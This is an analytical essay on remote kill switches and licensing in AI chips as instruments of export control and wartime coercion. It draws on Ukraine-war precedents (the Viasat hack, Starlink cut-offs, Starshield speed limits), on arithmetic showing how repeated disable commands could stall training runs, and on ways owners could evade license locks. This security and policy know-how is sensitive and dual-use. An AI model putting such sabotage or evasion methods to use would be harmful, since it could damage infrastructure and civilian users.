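# Remote disablement of AI chips as a wartime weapon, and chip designs that deny it

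## How an outsider could stop a chip that someone else owns

Remote disablement means stopping a computer chip from a distance, or slowing it until it is nearly useless, without its owner's consent. Since 2024, researchers have proposed building this capability into AI chips so that a government could enforce export controls or an AI treaty long after the chips leave the factory. But a government that can stop a smuggler's chips may also be able to stop a rival state's chips during a crisis. Anyone who would buy such chips or sign such a treaty therefore has a stake in whether engineers can design a chip that allows enforcement but prevents its use against a rival state in a crisis.

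### The chips, their makers and their buyers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. A single chip has little strategic importance, since leading developers train with very large numbers of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example. Governments that want to control AI have focused on the hardware because they can physically stop others from obtaining it. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out.

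Very few firms can make the best AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks the five largest designers, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American, and Huawei is Chinese. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Newcomers have not matched the equipment and experience these steps require. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC, at a similar scale or yield, for the packaging that joins processor to memory.

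The best chips come from the United States and a handful of its partners, and some customers, most obviously China, distrust all of them. The US government justified its October 2023 export restrictions by citing China's goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Trade has continued intermittently. In August 2026 Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 under case-by-case import licenses (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of US-licensed chips to China in a single quarter and then stopped shipping, according to Betz (*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The halt put in doubt what AsiaOne describes as a special licensing agreement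 between Washington and Beijing (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). A remote shutdown would target the chips that have already arrived, which a halt in shipments leaves running.

### Firmware, keys and signatures

Suppose a company in Jakarta owns an Nvidia H100. The chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, which probably do this kind of work. If Nvidia releases version 8 of the firmware, something has to verify that the file came from Nvidia before the chip accepts it.

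Nvidia solves this with a pair of keys, two very large, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into the hardware. Nvidia uses the private key and the firmware file to calculate a digital signature, a short string of data that is sent with the file. The chip then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if one character of the file has changed, and the public key does not help anyone forge a signature.

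With secure boot, the chip performs this check every time it starts and does not run firmware that fails. Secure boot alone would still let an owner who disliked something in version 8 reinstall version 7, which also carries a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only goes up. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip rejects all earlier versions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) notes that Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both features.

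All of this protects the Jakarta company from hackers. It also prevents the company from writing firmware for its own chip. Only the holder of the private firmware signing key (Nvidia in this example) can do that, and it can do so for every chip that carries the matching public key.

### Licensing as an answer to smuggling

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls apply when chips are sold, and smugglers have learned to pass the checks at that stage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China. Creating a shell company costs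 a few thousand dollars and takes days at most, but exposing one can take investigators years.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for technical proposals and hinted that chips with suitable built-in limits might escape export controls. In January 2024 CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. The same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described what has become the standard form of the idea, the offline license. This is a signed file that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip needs another. The file can reach the chip without a network connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in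 RAND's version a GPU whose license runs out falls to 1 percent of its performance, and that Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way. In April 2024 Petrie argued that a firmware update could bring licensing to existing chips within a year.

These are all hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions in a chip or its firmware that report on or restrict how the chip is used. They were soon proposed for international AI agreements as well as export control. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements, and six include a kill switch, offline licensing or both. More recently, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggested that governments require new AI chips to prove their location in order to function.

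### Why a smuggler's chip and a rival's chip look alike

The circuit that enforces a license checks a signature, a device number and a counter. It cannot detect why a license did or did not arrive. A stolen chip and a lawfully bought one run the same firmware with the same public key, so the license authority (whoever holds the private key that signs licenses) can cut off either. It can cut off one device, a warehouse or a whole country by leaving those device numbers off the list of chips that receive licenses.

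Part of the appeal of licensing is that it can affect many chips at once. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay all licenses if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which presents a later design, requires that nobody be able to exploit the mechanism to block legitimate use, but does not cover how authorities make their decisions. That is a reasonable limit for an engineering paper, but the paper therefore leaves out the main concern of a buyer who fears the license authority itself, because a refusal ordered by a hostile government would pass every technical check.

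Ansari reaches much the same view from the engineering side. He argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it gives a few chip-producing states leverage that importing states will resist. He contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off reactors remotely. A neutral body could control the disabling mechanism instead, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that it would be hard to find or create one that all the major powers trusted.

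### Three ways to stop a chip

The most direct method is a disable command, a signed message that makes a working chip stop. If the Jakarta chip had firmware that accepted such commands, the sender would need only a connection to it. Petrie observes, however, that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations that are physically shielded and away from the internet. A disable command may work best against law-abiding cloud companies, which were never its intended targets, because they cannot disconnect their chips from the network as easily as a smuggler can.

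An authority can refuse to renew a chip's license without sending the chip a signal. The chip counts down its allowance and stops or slows unless a new license arrives. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, and it works equally well whether or not the chip is connected. Location checks work the same way if the chip must pass them to keep running, because a chip that has gone offline cannot prove where it is and so loses its authorization.

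A hidden off-switch is an undisclosed way to stop a chip, added during design, manufacture or a later update. The trigger might be a message, a date or an odd pattern in the data. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than physical tampering, because tampering affects one chip at a time, while a flaw planted at the design house or factory affects an entire production run. The first two methods depend on rules that a buyer can read before paying, but a hidden switch has no published rules, and even a chip sold without a licensing feature could contain one.

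In practice, these categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, which is protected by the manufacturer's signature. Whoever holds the firmware signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key, shorten the allowance, or add a disable command to a chip that shipped without one, if the owner installs the update. The CNAS design of January 2024 would leave the owner little choice about installing it, because that design blocks chips with outdated firmware. This rule improves security, since old firmware has known holes, but it also means that a buyer's initial inspection of the chip does not cover the firmware it will have to run later.

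### What to ask of any design

The first question about a design is how fast and how widely it can stop a fleet. Warning time is the time between an authority's decision to cut off a fleet and the loss of a given share of its chips. The share must be stated because a fleet can lose a tenth of its chips long before it loses half.

Some designs let an authority disable chips by refusing to renew their licenses. If each license lasts for 30 days of continuous running, renewal dates are spread evenly across the month, and nobody holds spare licenses, then t/30 of the fleet will have stopped t days after the authority stops signing. Half will have stopped by day 15, nine-tenths by day 27 and all of it by day 30. If the whole fleet had renewed the day before the authority stopped signing, the owner would lose nothing for 29 days and then lose every chip at once. A disable command sent to connected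 chips, by contrast, might take minutes.

Disabling the chips could require the agreement of one official, a company acting under a government order, or several governments that have to sign together. Petrie points out that an attacker could also disable them permanently, without anyone's agreement, by destroying every copy of the license keys, which would make the key store a target.

An owner who is refused a license renewal finds out on the day the new license fails to arrive, and can use what remains of the old one to finish urgent work, move it elsewhere or negotiate. A hidden off-switch stops the chip without warning.

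A chip that stops because it lacks a license works again when it gets one, so the damage can end with the dispute. Some designs also blow microscopic fuses inside the chip if they detect tampering, and a later agreement cannot undo that damage. An owner cannot count on breaking the lock. Ansari judges that a state with a specialized laboratory could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands is economically implausible. If the firmware has a flaw, however, one exploit might free every chip running that version.

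But the mechanism exists to stop diverted chips, so it also matters how quickly it does so. Enforcement delay is how long a chip that is stolen, smuggled or used against the rules keeps running after the authority decides to stop it. If thieves take the Jakarta chip under the same 30-day license, it runs for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. This delay doesn't include the time it takes to notice the theft.

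In this simple case, the length of the license sets both the rival state's warning time and the delay in enforcing against a smuggler. With a one-year license, the rival has six months before it loses half its fleet, and the smuggler gets six months of free computing on average. A one-day license reduces both periods to almost nothing. Each spare license in storage adds a full license period to both. To avoid this tradeoff, a design needs a rule under which a few missing chips can be cut off quickly, but cutting off a nation's whole fleet is slow, needs more signatures, or leaves part of the computing power running.

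## What a remote shutdown could achieve in a crisis

Avoiding that tradeoff is worthwhile only if a remote shutdown could do serious harm and a government might order one. There is no public record of anyone shutting down another country's AI chips. But since 2022, there have been several cases in the war in Ukraine of someone remotely stopping equipment that soldiers or civilians needed. In some cases a remote command disabled the device itself, and in others a company stopped providing a service the device relied on.

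### Disabling a device: Melitopol and Viasat

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a farm equipment dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol. They took 27 machines and hauled some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. This account comes from one unnamed contact quoted by CNN (Fylyppov and Lister, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*). The German broadcaster DW found some support for it, reporting that Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the machines, also said a remote lock had stopped them. The lock was part of the machines' anti-theft equipment. Neither outlet identified who sent the command or how quickly it worked. CNN's contact said the thieves had found consultants to try to bypass the lock and could still sell the harvesters for parts.

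The lock stopped stolen machines without affecting anyone else's, which is close to what supporters of chip licensing have in mind. But DW also reported a complaint, from the long dispute over who may repair John Deere tractors, that the manufacturer could disable a vehicle for any reason.

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, on February 24, 2022, had no such justification. In a declaration included in *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), a notice from Norway's foreign ministry (Utenriksdepartementet), the EU blames Russia and says the attack came one hour before the invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how the attack worked. The attackers got in through a badly configured VPN appliance (a gateway for remote access), reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems, and sent legitimate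 management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine, dropped off the network, many within about 45 minutes.

Researchers still disagree about exactly what the attackers sent, as Valentino reports in *Aerospace America*, but they agree that the commands came through Viasat's own management network. A license authority would face the same danger, because any channel that lets it manage a fleet of chips would also let an intruder manage them.

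Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often quicker. However, Rob Joyce, a US National Security Agency official, said in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) that rebooting did nothing and the modems had to go back to the factory.

The military effect of the Viasat hack is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications. He later told Zetter, in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that the army mainly used land lines, that satellite was only a backup, and that units had kept coordinating. Some readers objected that land lines do not reach the front. The damage also spread to Germany, where it affected 5,800 wind turbines, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an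 American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). The turbines kept turning, but their operators could no longer control them remotely.

### Withdrawing a service: Starlink and Starshield

Both armies in Ukraine have relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, according to three people cited in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Engineers in California deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav, according to a summary of Reuters' findings that Liza Brovko wrote for the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Coverage had returned to Kherson by November 12, when residents were using a Starlink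 terminal in the city center after the Russians had retreated.

On February 5, 2026, SpaceX cut off every unregistered Starlink terminal in Ukraine, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026). Russian units, which had been using unauthorized terminals, lost their main means of exchanging data overnight. So did many Ukrainian units with gray-market terminals, as Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine* reported. A chip license that depended on a register would likewise cut off friendly owners who had not registered.

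BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) found mounting evidence that the cut-off had blunted Moscow's advance. Ukraine then made its largest territorial gains in more than two years. Semafor links these gains to Russia's loss of Starlink, though other changes at the front over those weeks may also have contributed. Russia adapted, and by November it was using its own new satellite network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine, Ukrainian intelligence told Reuters (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

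The case most relevant to chips began in October 2026, when Starshield service was restricted for Ukraine, a country the United States was supporting. Starshield is the military version of Starlink, and SpaceX provides it mainly under contracts with the Pentagon. On October 14, Ukrainian drones using it began losing their connection at speeds above 160 kilometers per hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Kyiv to stop its attacks on Russian refineries (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026).

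On the first day of the Starlink speed limits, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 percent below the previous month's average, according to Oko Gora, an open-source intelligence project cited in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). Kuragina also quotes a commander whose unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. Ukraine's defense minister announced on October 24 that full service was back (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*), but President Volodymyr Zelensky said on November 12 that the limits had returned. By late November they applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to military sources in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). Ukraine has not found a full substitute for Starlink, and Kuragina expects an independent satellite network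 to take years.

The history of these speed limits should worry anyone considering buying a chip with a built-in license. According to Meduza, the first limits took effect in early 2026 with the stated aim of helping Ukraine, because Russian drone units were using Starlink terminals to strike deep inside the country. Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, but Starshield also got a speed limit within the year.

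### From satellite terminals to AI chips

Today an AI chip, like a tractor, needs no ongoing service from its manufacturer, though it does need electricity, cooling and software. An expiring license would make it more like a Starlink terminal, which works only while its operator provides service. The owner would still have the chip, but could use it only as long as somebody abroad kept renewing the license.

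Some buyers of American weapons already worry that Washington could disable what they bought. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, discusses the rumor that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, has a secret kill switch. It has none, but it depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that come through the United States and that Washington can block. Kellerman argues that in wartime the US government could plausibly order companies to disable chips abroad as well.

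But a remote shutdown could reach only the chips that had the feature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. A country's fleet would become vulnerable gradually, as new chips replaced old ones. The share of computing at stake also depends on where a country gets its chips. Kellerman cites a median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Those chips would make up around 10 percent of the country's training capacity and 6 percent of its inference capacity (the computing that runs finished models). The higher estimates are 40 and 30 percent. If all the smuggled chips had needed licenses, refusing to renew the licenses would have hurt China's AI companies but not stopped them. Licensed chips that China had bought lawfully would add to the loss.

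### How training and serving respond to lost chips

In a large training run, thousands of chips each handle part of the data or part of the model, and they have to exchange results before any of them can go on to the next step. If one chip stops, the rest wait for it and the run halts. Engineers then restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and lose the work done since.

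Large training runs are often interrupted without sabotage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. More than 90 percent of the time still went into useful training. An operator used to such interruptions, with spare chips, could recover within an afternoon from a one-time loss of a few hundred chips.

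Repeated losses are much worse than a single one. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in each crash, but saving them also takes time. Suppose that a save takes C minutes and that crashes come every M minutes on average. John Young's 1974 approximation puts the best interval between saves at about √(2CM) minutes, and the run then wastes about √(2C/M) of its time. With one-minute saves and a crash every three hours, the waste is about 11 percent. If an attacker with a disable command stopped one chip every ten minutes, the waste would rise to about 45 percent. If each restart took five minutes, restarts would use up another 50 percent, and the run would make almost no progress. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, this would mean disabling only 144 a day, or about 0.14 percent.

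The operator could respond by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks to keep further commands out. Engineers could also let groups of chips work independently for longer before exchanging results, so that one failure does not stop the rest. Ansari reports that startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though these are small compared with the leading models.

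Refusing to renew licenses is a weaker way to disrupt a training run, because the owner can read the expiry dates. If 100,000 chips have 30-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates, one expires every 26 seconds, but the owner can remove each day's 3,300 or so expiring chips in a single planned restart. Over the month, the shrinking fleet could still do about 15 days' worth of the full fleet's work, which is enough to finish a run that is nearly done.

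Losing chips disrupts serving a finished model to users less than it disrupts training. The operator runs many separate copies of the model, and when one fails, the others take over its requests. An operator who loses 30 percent of the copies loses about 30 percent of capacity, which users might not notice at night but would at the busiest time of day. The share of capacity lost matches the share of chips lost only if whole copies fail together. If each copy runs on eight chips and 1 percent of all chips fail at random, 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent, of the copies will lose at least one chip. For copies that run on 72 chips each, it is about half. Operators can rebuild working copies from the surviving chips, as far as the wiring allows, so much of this extra loss would be temporary.

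### Who would go without

If a remote shutdown disabled half of a country's AI chips, its government could still pause training, ration consumer services and reserve the remaining chips for its intelligence agencies and armed forces. A general shutdown would therefore mostly harm civilian users, such as companies whose software and customer service run on AI models. To hurt the military directly, the attacker would have to know which chips the military was using. It could not learn this from a list of device numbers if the owner moved chips around or sold computing to many customers.

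Intelligence agencies can use large models to translate intercepts and sort images. With less computing power, they would fall behind on low-priority material first. The loss would become serious if an agency had to process a large amount of new information within hours, as it might at the start of a war.

Armed forces use AI both in data centers and on the weapons themselves. A drone that recognizes its target carries a small onboard processor, which a switch in data-center chips would not affect. Software for planning, logistics or choosing targets may run on larger machines that a shutdown could reach. The Ukrainian evidence from 2026 is about satellite links, so it is little guide to how much armies depend on AI, but it does show that dependence is more dangerous when a weapon needs the link while operating. Hits on Russian equipment fell so sharply in October because operators were steering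 drones over the link in flight. In other roles, losing a link causes delays. An artillery serviceman whom Kuragina quotes said that with live drone video the unit could observe a target and open fire within 3 to 5 minutes. Without it, crews would have to work from relayed coordinates, which is slower and less accurate.

An army that lost its data-center AI would probably be in the artillery crew's position, unless its commanders depended on those models for decisions made in seconds and had stopped practicing without them. Armies also adapt to such losses. Kuragina thinks the most realistic replacement for Starshield is a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones. Such drones would do more of their computing on board.

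Stopping a training run deprives a country of a model it would have had months later. This makes little difference to a crisis that ends in three weeks, but a large one if the crisis is about who builds the next model.

### Whether a government would use it

A common argument against the fear of a remote shutdown is that it would work only once. Afterwards the victim would replace its chips or break the lock, and other buyers would turn to domestic chips. Russia was using its own satellite network within nine months of losing Starlink. The manufacturer's government would also sacrifice its own companies' sales. The $2.4 billion of sales Nvidia made in China in one quarter is only part of what would be at risk, since customers in every other country might also stop buying.

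The Starshield limits weaken this argument. They appeared, disappeared and came back within about a month, and Ukraine kept using the service because it had no equivalent. A shutdown works only once if the victim can switch suppliers, but buyers who cannot get enough chips elsewhere may have to put up with several shutdowns.

The risk of escalation is a better reason to refrain from a remote shutdown. A government whose chips suddenly stop cannot tell whether the shutdown is the whole attack or the start of a larger one. The Viasat attack came an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, and military planners in other countries will remember that. If the chips support intelligence or early warning in a nuclear-armed state, even a limited shutdown could lead its leaders to expect a nuclear attack.

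Governments can also apply pressure by stopping chip sales. This carries less risk, and Washington has done it for years, but it leaves installed chips running. A cyberattack requires no special feature in the chips, but the attackers have to find a way in and may not be able to control how far the damage spreads, as happened with Germany's wind turbines. A shutdown by device number could be faster than an embargo and more precise than most cyberattacks, and the authority could reverse it by issuing new licenses.

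Officials might find a remote shutdown tempting because it is adjustable and, up to a point, deniable. Whoever set the Starshield limits could tighten them one day and loosen them the next. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that Zelensky told reporters SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed "some kind of technical issue". A senior US official told Reuters that the president had never asked for restrictions. Zelensky did not believe the technical explanation, and the story about the White House was public by the second day. A refused chip license would be even harder to deny, since only the license authority could have refused it. A hidden off-switch would be easier to deny, because a batch of dead chips can look like a manufacturing defect.

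A shutdown kills nobody directly, which makes it easier to order than an airstrike, but it may still lead to deaths. Ukrainian officials said that the speed limits slowed the interceptor drones they use against incoming Russian attack drones. Shutting down AI that supports air defense or hospitals could similarly put lives at risk.

The precedents suggest that a supplier is most likely to impose a partial, temporary restriction on a country that depends on it and cannot easily retaliate. A sudden, complete shutdown of a major rival in peacetime looks much less likely. But most of the reasons for restraint weaken once a war has begun, because the export market is gone and the escalation has already happened. American restraint in peacetime therefore offers little reassurance to a country that expects it might one day fight the United States.

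### Bargaining and the temptation to move first

Even an unused switch has some effect, because an importing government would have to consider it in every dispute, whether or not anybody mentioned it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the power of a state that controls a central point in an economic network to coerce others. Kellerman applies the idea to chips and points out that American firms' dominance in chip design would give Washington control of the central point.

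The shutdown switch would become less powerful as the importer replaced its foreign chips, so the country that controls it has a reason to use it while it still works. The importer can see this, and has a reason to prepare or to act first.

Attacking the license authority would be a strange way for an importer to protect itself from a remote shutdown. If its chips are fail-closed, meaning that they stop when authorization is missing, destroying the signing keys would shut down its own fleet. The importer is more likely to stockpile licenses, search for flaws in the firmware and keep its old chips working. It could also threaten to withhold something the chip supplier needs.

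A fast switch creates the worst incentive. A government that expects to lose its AI within minutes of a war breaking out has a reason to begin military operations while its chips still work. With staggered 30-day licenses, it could wait to see whether the authority refused to renew them. Warning time therefore protects the importer and gives both governments less reason to hurry.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

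*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the ability to sabotage a rival's AI could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack one another because each would be destroyed in return. The paper argues that a great power threatened with domination by a rival's AI would sabotage the project, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centers if those failed. Since each power can expect this from the others, none can count on winning a race, so all have a reason to hold back. To make the situation more stable, the paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centers away from cities.

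The paper also recommends AI chips that check their location and switch themselves off, or limit what they can do, outside authorized areas. It presents this as a way to keep chips from rogue actors, and expresses hope that even bitter adversaries will cooperate to avoid catastrophe. Kellerman finds the aim admirable but expects such chips to give the United States more coercive power.

Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that deterrence would hold. A rival may not know when to act, because a training run for a dangerous model may look much like any other from outside, whereas a missile launch is visible and its meaning is clear. The rival might strike too late, or strike a project that was never a threat. The threat to strike may also not be believable. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack,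 but under MAIM a state would have to attack first, and perhaps attack a nuclear power, because of something its target might be about to build.

How much sabotage would achieve is also uncertain. A single interruption may set a training run back only a few minutes, and developers can copy finished models, spread training across several sites and harden those sites against attack. Supporters can answer that sabotage need not do permanent damage. Frequent small interruptions could hold up a run for as long as they continued, as the arithmetic on checkpoints shows, and even the fear of them would give a developer less reason to race.

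A working remote shutdown would make the threat of sabotage more believable, because it could stop chips and keep them stopped without a missile strike. It would not help anyone judge when a rival's project had become dangerous. It would make the threat one-sided, since the United States could halt Chinese training runs on American chips, while China would have to choose between hacking and physical attack. Some proposals would let each bloc switch off the other's chips, which would restore the balance but leave both blocs' chips open to shutdown in any dispute.

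## Commands that switch a chip off from outside

The fastest remote shutdown would use a disable command. When Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring fleets of GPUs in December 2025, it said its GPUs contain no kill switches. But many of the parts that a disable command would need already exist, since the chips check signatures and their owners download files from Nvidia over the internet.

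### From an official's order to a halted chip

Suppose the Jakarta company's H100 had firmware that accepted disable commands, and an official in Washington decided to shut the chip off. Someone at the authority would write a short message containing the chip's device number, the instruction "off" and a message number, and sign it with the authority's private key. This would take minutes, and signing messages for 100,000 chips would take hardly longer, so only the number of people who have to agree to a mass shutdown would slow it at this stage.

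Delivering the command is harder. To reach a GPU, it has to pass through the server's operating system or its management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. The Jakarta company controls both. A program on the server also has to check regularly for new messages from the authority. If 90 percent of a fleet is connected and each connected server checks once an hour, at evenly spread times, half the fleet will have stopped after about 33 minutes and 90 percent after an hour. The unconnected 10 percent will keep running.

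The chip then checks the signature against its built-in public key, compares the device number with its own, and checks the message number. A signature on an old message stays valid, so without the last check, anyone who had recorded last year's "off" command could send it again, and an owner who had saved last year's "on" command could use it to undo a new shutdown. Petrie solves the same problem for licenses with a nonce, a random number that the chip generates and the authority has to sign. That works for a license, which the owner will request, but works badly for a command that the owner would rather not receive. A counter that only goes up, like the one that prevents firmware rollback, would suit commands better.

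If the message passes, the chip halts, either immediately or at the end of its current job. It has to store the command in memory that survives a power cut, or the owner could clear it by restarting the server. In Petrie's licensing design, by contrast, the usage allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so a restart leaves the chip locked until a new license arrives. A chip designed for disable commands runs until a command stops it, and its owner gets no warning unless the design provides for one.

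A second command, with the instruction "on" and a higher message number, restores the chip. The damage is therefore reversible in principle, but only if the halted chip can still read messages and the authority still has its key. If a war had cut the network, someone would have to carry the command file to the data center.

### The channels that manufacturers already run

Nvidia supplies customers with firmware and drivers, licenses for paid software, and a service that checks whether a GPU is genuine. It could withhold any of these from one company or a whole country, but most of the chips would keep working.

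Owners install firmware themselves. According to Nvidia's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers one of its current AI servers, an administrator downloads the files from a support portal, logs in to the server with the owner's password, installs the files, and cycles the power to activate the new GPU firmware. If Nvidia stopped supplying updates, running GPUs would keep running and old drivers would keep working. The GPUs would also restart normally, because the startup check happens inside the GPU before the operating system can communicate with it (Red Hat, 2026).

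The owner would lose access to fixes. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a fault that made GPUs hang after running continuously for more than 60 days. An owner cut off before that release would have had to live with the hangs, or perhaps restart every machine in time to avoid them. Unrepaired security holes would be worse. Withholding fixes could do real harm over several years, but it would be useless in a three-week crisis.

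An update could be more dangerous than a missing one if it contained a disable command. The owner can test it on a single server first, but the test would not reveal an undisclosed function that needs a trigger to activate.

License servers come closest to a remote shutdown. Nvidia charges for software that lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one real one) share a GPU. According to Nvidia's current documentation, a virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server keeps full capability for seven days by default, then its performance degrades. A valid license restores performance immediately.

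Withdrawing Nvidia's license service would slow running workloads even without a restart. Customers on the default setting would have about a week's warning, and then all of them would lose performance at nearly the same time. A machine that shut down during that week would return its license and have only 20 minutes of full performance when it started again.

But this affects only the licensed software, which an AI developer who runs programs directly on the GPU doesn't need. Customers can also run their own license server and set a different grace period, and Nvidia lets machines without a network connection use a license file installed locally. Either arrangement could keep them going until the licenses they already held ran out. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, which covers an older branch of the software, lists several uses that have no technical lock, where Nvidia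 enforces licensing only through the license agreement. Where that branch did use a technical lock, the final restriction was harsher, because after 24 hours without a license, programs could no longer use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs.

A GPU proves what it is through attestation, in which it produces a signed report on its hardware and firmware and a verifier compares it with reference values from Nvidia. This matters most in confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data even from the company that owns the server. In that mode, a GPU accepts work only after someone marks it as ready. Nvidia leaves this to the user or the user's management software, and Google Cloud instructs customers to do it after every reboot. Withdrawing attestation would therefore take effect only at restart, and only for owners who require a GPU to pass before they mark it as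 ready. Someone who controls the virtual machine could do more damage by removing the ready mark after attestation. Nvidia (2025) warns that the driver then fails to load until the whole virtual machine is reset.

Customers depend on Nvidia for the checks themselves. Intel notes that even a verifier running on the customer's own machine needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate information. Nvidia also announced that from August 15, 2025 its attestation services would require a key tied to a customer account, which would make it easier to refuse a particular customer. If Nvidia refused a hospital or bank that required proof of confidentiality, that customer might have to stop using GPUs that still worked.

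Nvidia can also revoke the certificates used to authenticate a GPU or a version of its software. A sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists a certificate as good and schedules the next update for a day later, so a verifier that saved such a reply might take a day to detect a revocation. The GPU then fails attestation but keeps running, so revocation has no effect on an owner who doesn't use attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, written for its older Python tools, recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement. A cloud company whose software automatically drops any GPU that fails attestation would lose the use of it within about a day, and revoking one software version could affect every customer still running that version.

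To use these services to disable chips, Nvidia would have to write firmware that carries out disable commands and persuade owners to install it. It would also need a program on each server to fetch the commands. The monitoring software announced in December 2025 could not serve as that program in its current form, because it can only read data from GPUs, not change their settings.

### Whom a command can reach

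As Petrie warned, an "off" signal may never reach shielded, offline chips in unknown places. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) likewise write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities have to know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They list chip kill switches among the controls to apply at data centers and see no technological hurdles to such controls. But they say that mechanisms built into the chips themselves still lack working prototypes.

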